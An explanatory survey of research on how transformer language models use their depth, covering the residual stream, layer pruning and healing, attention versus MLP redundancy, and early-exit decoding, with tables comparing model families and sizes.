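# How the use of network depth changes as language models grow

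## What does it mean for a model to use its depth?

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the output of the layer below. The number of layers is the model's depth. Small models have around twenty or thirty, and the largest open ones have more than ninety. A standard transformer runs each layer once per token, in order, so depth limits how many computations the model can do in sequence before it predicts the next token.

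Deeper models tend to be better. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the benchmark scores of 132 open models with their depth. Depth predicted the score even after they controlled for other things that grow with size, though the returns diminish. It is less clear what the added layers do. They could let a model build later results on earlier ones, which a shallow model has too few layers to do, or they could spread the same work over more steps. The answer matters to anyone who wants cheaper models, because idle layers could be removed. It also matters to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. They need to know which layers to search for the computation behind an unsafe behaviour, and they often search a small model first.

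### The running sum

Most of the models in these studies share a design known as pre-norm. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and a layer changes that vector in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens. Then the MLP, a small neural network, works on each token separately. If hᵢ₋₁ is the vector that enters layer i, the two updates are

uᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + Attention(Norm(hᵢ₋₁))

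hᵢ = uᵢ + MLP(Norm(uᵢ))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size, but only for the part that is about to read it. The unscaled vector carries on along the main line. Neither part replaces that vector, since each only adds its output to it. Write aᵢ for what attention adds and mᵢ for what the MLP adds, and the final vector of a model with n layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

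Here h₀ is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token. At the end, the model rescales hₙ once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and the number of entries in it is the model's width.

Each layer's share can be only partly read off from the sum. What layer 20 adds depends on everything that layers 1 to 19 wrote, so deleting an early term changes the later terms too. Early features also have to compete with all later additions, because every layer reads the same stream, as the Qwen Team at Alibaba points out in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

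Some of the large models of 2026 no longer add in quite this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes four parallel residual vectors, stacked into a matrix X, with the update

Xᵢ = BᵢXᵢ₋₁ + CᵢF(AᵢXᵢ₋₁)

where F is attention or an MLP, A blends the four vectors into one input, C spreads the output back over them, and B mixes them with one another. The rows and columns of B each sum to one, so the total over the four vectors is still a running sum, with weights that depend on the input. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four branches but drops the mixing, which leaves each branch a plain accumulator. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, goes further. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), its layers fall into eight blocks, and each read weighs up the embedding, the summaries of finished blocks and the sum so far in the current block, at most nine vectors in all. Csordás and colleagues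 worked with plain pre-norm models, as did Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. Their results may not hold for these newer designs.

### Ways of looking inside

Relative depth is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. Layer 14 of 28 and layer 32 of 64 both have a relative depth of 0.5, so they can be matched when comparing the two models, but they may do different jobs.

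Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). If a layer changes (4, 0) to (4, 1), the cosine between the two is 0.97, so the direction barely changed. Csordás and colleagues instead compare what a layer adds with the stream it adds to. Adding (0, 1) to (4, 0) gives a cosine of 0, which they read as writing a new feature. Adding (−1, 0) gives −1, which they read as erasing an existing feature, and adding (1, 0) gives 1, which they read as strengthening it. They warn that this reading is rough. For example, a layer that adds (−1, 1) erases one feature and writes another, but its cosine of −0.71 suggests only erasure.

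The logit lens takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the model's final steps to it, skipping the remaining layers. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the lens might rank "a" first after layer 10 and "Paris" first from layer 22 onward. Hu and colleagues measure how far such an early prediction is from the final one, either by KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) or by counting how many of the top five tokens agree. Middle layers may hold information in a form that the output matrix cannot read, so the lens can show nonsense even when "Paris" is already there. The tuned lens addresses this by training a small correction for each layer that brings the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. However, this correction is an extra trained component and may itself do a little of the predicting.

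Both lenses only observe the model, whereas layer skipping is a causal intervention. The researcher sets hᵢ equal to hᵢ₋₁, lets the rest of the model run, and looks at what changed. For example, skipping layer 9 on the prompt "7 + 5 =" might lower the probability of "12" from 0.9 to 0.2. Csordás and colleagues also record how much the output of every later layer changes, as a share of its normal size. They keep the largest change over all tokens and prompts rather than the average, because some layers might matter only rarely.

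A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's internal vectors. For example, a probe might learn to tell true sentences from false ones using the vectors after layer 12 for a thousand sentences, half of them true. Researchers often score the probe on new sentences using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A high score means that the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

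### Three senses of "use"

Saying that a model "uses" a layer could mean that removing the layer hurts the output, that the layer changes the representation, or that later layers compute something from what it wrote. People easily confuse these senses, and the methods above do not all measure the same one.

A made-up model with four layers shows how much they can differ. It leaves out the rescaling, and its residual stream holds three numbers: an answer score, a scratch number and an idle number that nothing reads. The model answers "Paris" if the answer score ends above zero and "Lyon" if it ends below. The answer score starts at −1.5 and the other two numbers start at zero. With all four layers in place, the answer score ends at 1.5.

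| Layer | What it does | Final answer score if skipped | Effect of skipping on later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 1 to the scratch number | 0.5 (Paris) | Layer 3 adds nothing |
| 2 | Adds 5 to the idle number | 1.5 (Paris) | None |
| 3 | Adds the scratch number to the answer score | 0.5 (Paris) | None |
| 4 | Adds 2 to the answer score | −0.5 (Lyon) | No later layers |

Layer 2 changes the representation by far the most but contributes nothing to the answer. Removing layer 4 is the only removal that changes the answer, although no later computation builds on that layer. Layer 1 is the only one that a later layer builds on, but the model still answers "Paris" without it.

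The choice of output measure also matters. If the score is the gap between the logits of the two words, it captures the drop in the probability of "Paris" from 82% to 62% when layer 1 is skipped. A test that only checks whether the answer is right would miss this drop. The losses are also not additive, since skipping layers 1 and 3 together reduces the score by exactly as much as skipping either alone. The logit lens would show "Lyon" after every layer but the last, and a probe would find the scratch number after layer 4, even though nothing uses it after that point.

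In real models, which rescale the vector, even layer 2 would have an effect, because making the vector longer causes Norm to shrink everything else in it. But the senses of using depth still conflict in real models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found many late layers that resemble layer 4. Skipping them has little effect on later layers and hardly any on later tokens, but it still changes the current prediction.

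### Three ways to grow

"Larger" is just as ambiguous. A model can gain layers, gain width or other capacity within each layer, or keep its shape and get more or better training.

In the Qwen2.5 family, which many depth studies rely on, larger models don't always have more layers. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven open sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with 24, 28, 36, 28, 48, 64 and 80 layers. The 3B model is deeper than the 7B. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so the number of layers can't explain the differences between them. The 7B model has bigger layers, with 28 attention heads (parallel units inside attention) against 12. The 32B model has a third more layers than the 14B, 64 against 48, but more than twice the parameters, because its layers are also bigger.

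Much of the recent growth within layers has come from adding experts. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters without lengthening the sequence of steps.

Models with the same architecture can be trained differently. DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning model R1 have the same 61 layers, as Raschka notes in *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, but differ in their training recipe, so any difference in how they use those layers must come from training. Training can also differ unintentionally in comparisons across model sizes. The base models that Hu and colleagues compare are maths-specialised at 1.5B and 7B but general at 14B and 32B, so a trend across those sizes could reflect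 the maths training. Their instruction-tuned models make a cleaner comparison because they are the standard versions at all four sizes.

### More layers or more experts?

The counts below come from the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V4 reports, Moonshot's model card *Kimi K3*, and, for the other models, Raschka's gallery of architectures. In *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka links most entries to a technical report and the model's public configuration file.

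| Model | Year | Type | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | Dense | 1.5 billion | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | Dense | 72 billion | 80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | Experts | 671 billion | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | Experts | 235 billion | 94 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Experts | 1 trillion | 61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | Experts | 117 billion | 36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 2025 | Experts | 355 billion | 92 |
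| GLM-5 | 2026 | Experts | 744 billion | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | Experts | 1.6 trillion | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Experts | 2.8 trillion | 93 |

Between GPT-2 XL and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the parameter count rose about a thousandfold. The layer count rose by 13.

Since late 2024, the largest open models have grown mostly by adding experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than twice the parameters of V3 but the same 61 layers. Kimi K2 also has 61 layers, with more experts than V3. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has twice the parameters of GLM-4.7, with more experts and 14 fewer layers. The clear exception is Kimi K3, which has 93 layers to K2's 61, and 896 experts to K2's 384. Even there, the extra layers account for a factor of only about 1.5 in the 2.8-fold increase in parameters, and the rest came from making each layer bigger. K3 also has one layer fewer than Qwen3-235B, a model a twelfth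 of its size. Not all developers have followed K3 to this depth. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists as added in September, has 70 layers.

Models within a single release tend to differ in several dimensions at once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers, a width of 4,096 and 256 selectable experts per layer, while the larger V4-Pro has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 384 selectable experts per layer. Any difference between the two models could come from any of these three. Layers within a model can also differ in kind. Of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, 69 use a more efficient form of attention that keeps a compressed memory of earlier text, and only 24 can attend to earlier tokens individually.

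The table omits the leading closed models because, as far as the public record shows, their makers do not disclose depth. The long-context benchmark *HELMET* (2024) has question marks for both architecture and parameter count in its list of tested models for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. That list is two years old, but there is little sign that labs have become more open since. Raschka (2026), in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, finds that even the papers on open-weight models from industry labs often give less detail than they used to. Readers can still find the number of layers in an open-weight model from its configuration file.

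## How many layers can be removed, and can larger models spare more?

The most direct way to test whether a model needs a layer is to remove it. In 2024, several groups found that popular open models could lose a quarter of their layers, and sometimes half, and still pass multiple-choice exams. More recent tests show that models with layers removed lose much of their ability to do arithmetic and write code, and that retraining restores only part of it.

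### Cutting out a block

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, started from the running sum. If the residual vector changes slowly, layer 40 receives almost the same input whether or not layer 39 has run, so the model should survive without layer 39. The same goes for a block of n layers, provided the vector that leaves the block resembles the one that entered it. They measure the resemblance by angular distance:

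d = (1/π) · arccos( xₗ · xₗ₊ₙ / (‖xₗ‖ ‖xₗ₊ₙ‖) )

Here xₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and the fraction inside the brackets is the cosine similarity. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. If a block changes (4, 0) to (4, 1), the distance is about 0.08. The distance is measured at the last token of each text, because only that token's vector can include information from the whole text, and averaged over many texts.

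The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Choose how many layers to remove, n.
2. Compute the distance across every possible block of n consecutive layers.
3. Pick the block with the smallest distance.
4. Delete it, and feed the vector that used to enter the block straight into the first layer after it.
5. If needed, heal the model with a short round of training.

Healing helps because the first layer after the gap receives an input slightly different from any it received in training. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. They used QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the model at low precision and training only small added matrices.

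In most of the seven models Gromov and colleagues tested, the best blocks to cut were in the deeper part of the stack, but never included the last layer. This suggested a simpler method that needs no measurement, which is to delete the n layers just before the last one. In a model with L layers, these are layers L − n to L − 1. Removing 32 layers from an 80-layer model this way deletes layers 48 to 79, so the output of layer 47 passes directly to layer 80. Without healing, this method soon reduces exam scores to the level of guessing. After healing, it does nearly as well as the method that uses measurements. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join rather than teaching the model new facts.

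### The exam results of 2024

They tried this on models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed close to the original as they removed layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in the first Qwen models.

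After healing, the next-token loss rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed and didn't jump where MMLU scores collapsed. On GSM8K (school maths word problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text), Llama 2 70B got worse as soon as it lost any layers.

Gromov and colleagues considered that deep layers might matter more for complicated computation than for stored knowledge, or that they might matter whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers. To test which explanation was right, they had the pruned model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, which favours the first explanation. But the test is weak, because writing out the reasoning cut the unpruned model's score from about 69% to about 43%, so the model was probably getting little use out of it.

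They also noticed that the larger Llama 2 models could lose a larger share of their layers before performance fell, and offered two explanations. Smaller models may be more heavily trained for their size, which leaves fewer parameters to spare. Or answering an exam question may take some fixed number of layers, in which case an 80-layer model could lose a larger share than a 32-layer one. They did not test either idea.

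### Scoring layers one at a time

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, dropped the requirement that the deleted layers be neighbours. They gave each layer a block influence score,

BIᵢ = 1 − average cosine similarity between hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ,

where the average runs over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer that barely turns the residual vector scores close to zero. They then deleted the layers with the lowest scores, mostly without any healing.

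They removed 9 of the 32 layers from a compressed copy of Llama 2 7B, and its MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4 while its perplexity rose from 8 to 41. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a model that guesses evenly among eight tokens has a perplexity of 8. By this measure, the model had become about five times worse at predicting text, even though its MMLU score did not fall.

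The last layer was again an exception. Removing it raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 7.6 to 13.4. Nearly all of the increase came from losing the layer's MLP, since removing only the attention part left perplexity at 7.65. Men and colleagues suspect that the final MLP works as part of the output step.

These models all date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones seem to tolerate the loss of fewer layers before healing. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the block influence method to Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers. Removing 9 layers raised average perplexity above 2,000. The two experiments used different texts, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 41 and 2,000. The gap fits the idea that longer training leaves fewer layers to spare, since Meta trained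 Llama 3.1 on several times as much text as Llama 2. Yun and colleagues' own method, which groups similar layers and spreads the deletions across the groups, did better, but removing 7 layers still raised perplexity from 8.5 to 42.

Healing still largely restores the exam scores of some newer models. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers by block influence and then retrained the models. Llama 3.1 8B kept 98% of its MMLU score and Mistral 7B kept 91%. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from about 74% to 40%, so the Qwen family, the most fragile in 2024, remains so. Part of the reason may be which layers resemble each other. Yun and colleagues found that in Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, a layer's input mostly resembles that of its neighbours, while in Qwen3 it resembles the inputs of layers across much of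 the network. A method that looks for one block of near-duplicate layers suits the first pattern better.

### Attention is easier to remove than the MLPs

The two parts of a layer, attention and the MLP, are not equally dispensable. *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scored them separately with the same cosine measure and removed the lowest scorers without healing. Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, averaged 68.2 over eight tests. The average fell to 60.7 when eight whole layers were removed, to 61.9 when eight MLPs were removed, and to 68.1 when eight attention parts were removed.

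Larger cuts worked too. With half of its 80 attention parts removed, Llama 2 70B ran 48% faster and its score dropped from 73.9 to 71.5. The journal version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports a 1.8% loss for Llama 3 70B after the same cut. It traces the redundancy to each token attending to few others, the vectors of different tokens having become alike, and attention outputs being small compared with the residual stream. The redundancy also appears in models with random weights, so some of it comes from the architecture. A small change to the stream therefore does not prove that training left a part idle.

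All eight tests in the 2024 comparison ask the model to choose between given answers, which limits what the averages can show. Even among such tests, the effect of removing parts of a model varies. When He and colleagues removed 16 MLPs from Llama 2 70B, its MMLU score rose from 68.5 to 69.1. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the same model's score fell from 83.8 to 53.6, close to the 50 expected from random guessing.

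### What healing does not bring back

Shrestha and colleagues studied how well pruned models can recover when they have to generate an answer rather than choose one from given options. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. To heal each pruned model, they trained it on the unpruned model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts. This worked better than training on the answers that came with the dataset.

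After 8 of its 32 layers were removed, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original score on seven multiple-choice tests and 63.4% on four generative tests (maths problems, two sets of coding tasks and news summaries). The other three models, pruned the same way, kept less than half of their original scores on the generative tests.

Some of that gap comes from the way retention is calculated. On PIQA, a model chooses between two ways of doing an everyday task, so guessing scores 50%. Pruning lowered Llama's score from about 80% to about 73%, which counts as 91% retention. But the pruned model kept only about three quarters of its lead over guessing, which is no better than the 76% it kept on GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing. The two kinds of test do still differ, since the coding scores fell much further, to 63% and 39% of the original.

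More favourable training did not close the gap. In the strongest attempt on maths, Shrestha and colleagues had the original, unpruned models write eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They retrained every weight of the pruned models on these solutions, then tested them on new problems of the same type.

| Model | Before pruning | After pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
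| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Incorrect training solutions explain little of this for Llama and Qwen, because 86% of Llama's solutions and 94% of Qwen's were correct. Only 43% of Mistral's were correct, which may have held it back. In a separate run with ten times as much general training data, Qwen's GSM8K retention rose from 33% to 54%, but it got worse on one of the coding tests and on summaries, so its generative average hardly changed.

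Removing a single layer sometimes caused a sharp drop in maths or coding performance, while summaries mostly stayed intact. The sensitive layers were at different depths in different models. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying six eggs a day, but then wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 instead of 192.

To rule out the possibility that errors like this come from losing track during a long answer, Shrestha and colleagues asked for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answer is one digit, and checked only the first token of the reply. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%, and healing raised it to 51.1%. In a second test, Qwen2.5 7B had to complete 200 Python expressions, each missing its final closing bracket. The intact model supplied the right bracket 85% of the time, the pruned model 40% and the healed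 one 49.5%. Both tasks need only a short answer, so the pruned models had lost something more basic than fluency.

Still, pruned models fail at maths mainly because of faulty reasoning, not poor arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues had another AI model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the healed one. Pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while reasoning errors stayed at about two thirds. But the healed model got about 71% of all problems wrong, against 11% for the intact one. Reasoning errors therefore rose from roughly 7% to 47% of all problems, a much larger increase in percentage points than for calculation errors.

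These models may just have needed much more training. The best public test of that is Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which Nvidia removed half the layers. Nvidia then trained it to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens, nearly 300 times as much text as Gromov and colleagues used for healing. After a further round of training by Shrestha and colleagues, Minitron scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the score they compare it with, and it still failed at the one-digit sums. The comparison is imperfect because Minitron lost twice the share of layers, and Nvidia reports better results from an unreleased version that went through several more stages of training. The result shows that 94 billion tokens were not enough for this model, but not that recovery is impossible.

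Removing fewer layers harms generation less, but even small cuts lower performance, whereas MMLU scores stay roughly level at first. After healing, Llama 3.1 8B kept 86% of its generative performance with 2 layers removed, 80% with 3, 70% with 6 and 63% with 8. Removing 8 layers made it 1.3 times as fast.

### When "reasoning" means multiple choice

One study seems to contradict all this. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, conclude that reasoning is remarkably resilient to pruning and that question answering is fragile. They model the score of a pruned model as

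S = S₀ · P₀ · (1 − r)^α

where S₀ is the score before pruning, r is the share removed, P₀ is a fitted constant and α sets how fast the score falls. For reasoning they find α = 0.22 and P₀ = 0.95, so a model that loses half its parameters should keep about 82% of its score. For question answering α is 2.42 and P₀ is 1.45, which leaves 27%.

The choice of tests mostly explains the conflict. Sengupta and colleagues' reasoning category consists of PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and two sets of science questions, all of them multiple-choice, with no maths problems or code. Their question-answering category is a single test, CoQA, in which the model reads a passage and answers in its own words. The fragile category is therefore the one that requires generation, which agrees with Shrestha and colleagues. The answer format is a likelier cause than the damage to knowledge retrieval that Sengupta and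 colleagues suggest, because CoQA supplies the relevant passage. Their follow-up on the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b also suggests this, since CoQA scores collapsed (α = 3.53) while scores on a multiple-choice question-answering test declined gradually (α = 0.52).

The formula predicts that a model that loses 90% of its parameters keeps 57% of its reasoning score. Llama 2 13B, which starts at 67%, would therefore fall to 38%, close to the floor of about 35% that guessing would score on the same five tests. In a fit of this kind, a curve that flattens because it has reached the guessing level looks like resilience. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't describe a floor, yet they recommend removing 60 to 70% of a model meant for reasoning-heavy work. That advice is unsuitable for maths or programming.

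The figures above for the law also combine layer merging with two kinds of pruning that leave the number of layers unchanged: deleting single weights and narrowing the model. For layer merging alone, the formula explains only a fifth of the variation, and the fitted curve starts at 54% of the original score even for the smallest cuts.

### Redundant for which purpose?

A test that only checks which answer ranks first can miss a large drop in the probability of the right one, as in the made-up model with four layers. So a model can keep its exam results while its predictions of ordinary text get worse. Generation is more sensitive to such a drop, because a poor token can also harm the ones that follow.

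Whether a layer is redundant depends on the test. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found in three model families that the choice of what to preserve changed which layers looked removable, and suggests that there may be no universal ranking of layers. The method of choosing layers also matters. Gromov et al. cut one continuous block from Llama 2 70B, and its MMLU score held until more than 40% of the layers were gone, with only modest help from healing. He et al. removed the 16 layers of the same model that scored lowest individually, a fifth of the total, and MMLU fell from 68.5 to 29.3, which suggests that layers that each do little can matter a great deal together.

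If a model recovers after retraining, or "healing", the remaining layers can do the work now, but the deleted layer may well have been doing it before. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reports that models that randomly skip layers during training cope better with losing layers afterwards. The number of layers a model can spare therefore depends partly on how it was trained, and is not a measure of how much depth the task requires.

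### Comparing sizes within one family

The fairest way to test whether larger models can spare more layers is to prune two sizes from the same family in the same way. The table shows six such comparisons, all without healing. A model that can spare the removed layers should keep its scores high and its perplexity low.

| Models | Removal | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
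| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | About a quarter of layers | Summary score | 19.4 → 0.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 | Men and colleagues |
| Baichuan 2, 7B and 13B | About a quarter of layers | Summary score | 20.8 → 0.0 | 25.0 → 15.1 | Men and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Half of attention parts | Average of four tests | 67.6 → 55.4 | 75.1 → 73.3 | He and colleagues |
| Llama 2, 13B and 70B | A fifth of layers | MMLU | 55.1 → 53.8 | 68.5 → 29.3 | He and colleagues |
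| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 9 of 36 and 11 of 40 layers, spread over groups | Perplexity | 14 → 152 | 12 → 37 | Yun and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 9 of 36 and 11 of 40 layers, in one block | Perplexity | 14 → 1,055 | 12 → over 2,000 | Yun and colleagues |

The larger model does better in four of the six comparisons. The difference is most striking in summarization, where the 7B models stopped producing usable summaries but the 13B models did not. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as a model writes and that larger models resist this better, but they say the reasons need more study.

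The two exceptions show how much the results depend on the pruning method. With Qwen3, the 14B model does far better than the 8B when the deleted layers are spread out, and worse when they form a single block, although it also lost a slightly larger share of its layers. Llama 2 70B collapsed on MMLU when the layers to remove were chosen by the same score-based selection that Gromov and colleagues' block method outperformed. Larger models may have more layers to spare, but identifying them takes a better method.

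Sengupta and colleagues write in their results that larger models have stronger buffers against pruning, but in their conclusion that sensitivity increases with scale. Their fitted curves for OPT, an older model family from Meta, suggest that these claims can both be true. On these curves, the 30B model keeps 85% of its original score with 25% removed, while the 1.3B model keeps 65%. With 75% removed, both keep a little under half. The larger model loses less from small cuts, then declines faster as more is removed. These curves again pool all three kinds of pruning, so they are only indirect evidence about layers.

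*FoldGPT* (2024) reports that only two consecutive layers of TinyLlama met its similarity threshold for removal, while Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B had longer runs of such layers. But Gemma 2B is only about twice the size of TinyLlama, so size alone may not explain the difference.

None of these pairs isolates the effect of depth, because the larger models again have wider layers as well as more of them. The attention that Llama 3 70B can spare could be due to its extra width as easily as its extra layers.

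## How early is the answer settled, and is it earlier in larger models?

Pruning removes the same layers for every token, whereas early exit keeps the whole model but stops partway through the layers for some tokens. In a 32-layer model, the "is" in "The capital of France is Paris" might need 10 layers and "Paris" 25. A system that could detect when to stop could then skip 22 layers for "is" and 7 for "Paris".

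This works only under two assumptions, either of which can fail while the other holds. Many tokens have to be easy, meaning that the model's top choice stops changing well before the last layer. The middle layers also have to hold their predictions in a form that the output matrix or a small added component can read.

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) built CALM on T5, a Google model with one stack of layers for reading and another for writing. For each token, CALM skips the remaining writing layers once a confidence score passes a threshold, and it ran up to three times as fast as the full model. They also tested an oracle that stopped at the earliest layer whose top token matched the full model's, which no real system could know in advance. On news summaries, the oracle needed an average of only 1.53 of the 8 writing layers, with almost no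 loss of quality. But T5's reading stack had already processed the article, and training had rewarded good predictions at every layer.

In ordinary models, the answer can settle late. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, traced one coding prompt through the first Llama 7B and found that tokens needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, was displaced between layers 22 and 26, and then returned. The "for" that opens a loop, which looks easy to predict, needed all 32 layers. LayerSkip tries to make predictions settle earlier by randomly skipping layers during training (later ones more often) and adding a prediction loss at intermediate layers.

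### A score for early exit

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how well recent models suit early exit without special training. For an exit after layer l in a model with L layers, they define the skip ratio as

wₗ = (L − l) / L

They then measure how closely the output at layer l resembles the output at the last layer, using cosine similarity. They tried this with residual vectors, with logits and with the ten top-ranked tokens, and based their score on the logits, which affected early-exit performance most. A linear rescaling maps the similarity onto a range from 0 to 1. If S̃ₗ is the rescaled value, the adaptability of layer l is

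Aₗ = S̃ₗ^α · wₗ^(1−α)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much faithfulness counts relative to speed. Leaving a 32-layer model after layer 24 gives a skip ratio of 0.25. If the rescaled similarity is 0.81 and the weights are equal (α = 0.5), the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The model's early-exit adaptability score, or EAS, is the average of Aₗ over every layer except the last.

The score has a narrow practical range. With equal weights, a 32-layer model would score about 0.67 if all its layers gave the final logits, and about 0.47 if its middle layers gave logits unrelated to the final ones (a cosine of 0, which maps to 0.5). Wei and colleagues do not report which α they used, so these figures are only a guide. Still, the figures suggest that a difference of 0.05 between two models is substantial, and that a score in the low 0.4s means very little agreement with the final output.

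### Larger models and newer models

Wei and colleagues report that suitability for early exit mostly rises with size within the Llama 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 families, but falls from one generation of models to the next. They attribute the rise to redundancy among the added layers, and the fall to training methods that leave less redundancy. They also point out that developers often train their small models to imitate their largest one, which may make the small ones less redundant. Part of the rise with size could therefore come from training.

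Their own scores do not show a steady decline across generations.

| Model | Year | EAS | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
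| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The Llama score drops once, after Llama 2, and then stays roughly level, while the Qwen score rises with every generation. A 2025 model has the highest score, though it is also larger than the 7B and 8B models. The claim still has some support, because apart from gpt-oss-20b, every newer model listed scores below Llama 2 7B unless its developers trained it for early exit. But this looks more like a one-time drop after Llama 2 than a continuing trend.

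The last two columns come from an oracle test. For each new token, Wei and colleagues ran all the layers, found the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final layer's, and used that layer's top token. They set the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the original. The figures are percentages of the stack, so Llama 2 7B skipped about one and a half of its 32 layers per token on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B skipped about one layer for every 17 tokens.

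Wei and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what early exit can save, but the bound holds only for this rule, which requires similar logits across the whole vocabulary. That is much stricter than requiring the same top token. Since the test runs every layer anyway, it could use a rule that stops as soon as the top token matches the final one, and this would reproduce the original text exactly. In the example from Elhoushi and colleagues, such a rule would have skipped about a quarter of the layers.

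The score also depends on the middle layers being readable, because Wei and colleagues apply the output matrix to them directly. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) tested this kind of direct reading on vectors from layer 12 of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B. He counted a prediction as acceptable if it was among the full model's most likely tokens, the ones that together hold 90% of the probability. Direct readings were acceptable at most 1.4% of the time, but training a single matrix to translate that layer for the output step raised the figure to between 61% and 78%. A low EAS can therefore mean that the model settles late, or only that its middle layers use a different format.

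Other measurements give little support to the idea that larger models settle earlier. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) tracked entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over tokens. Within a family, the curves for small and large models nearly coincide when plotted against relative depth, which suggests that a larger model goes through the same stages in finer steps. This result does not directly contradict the size trend in EAS, because entropy doesn't show which token is ranked first.

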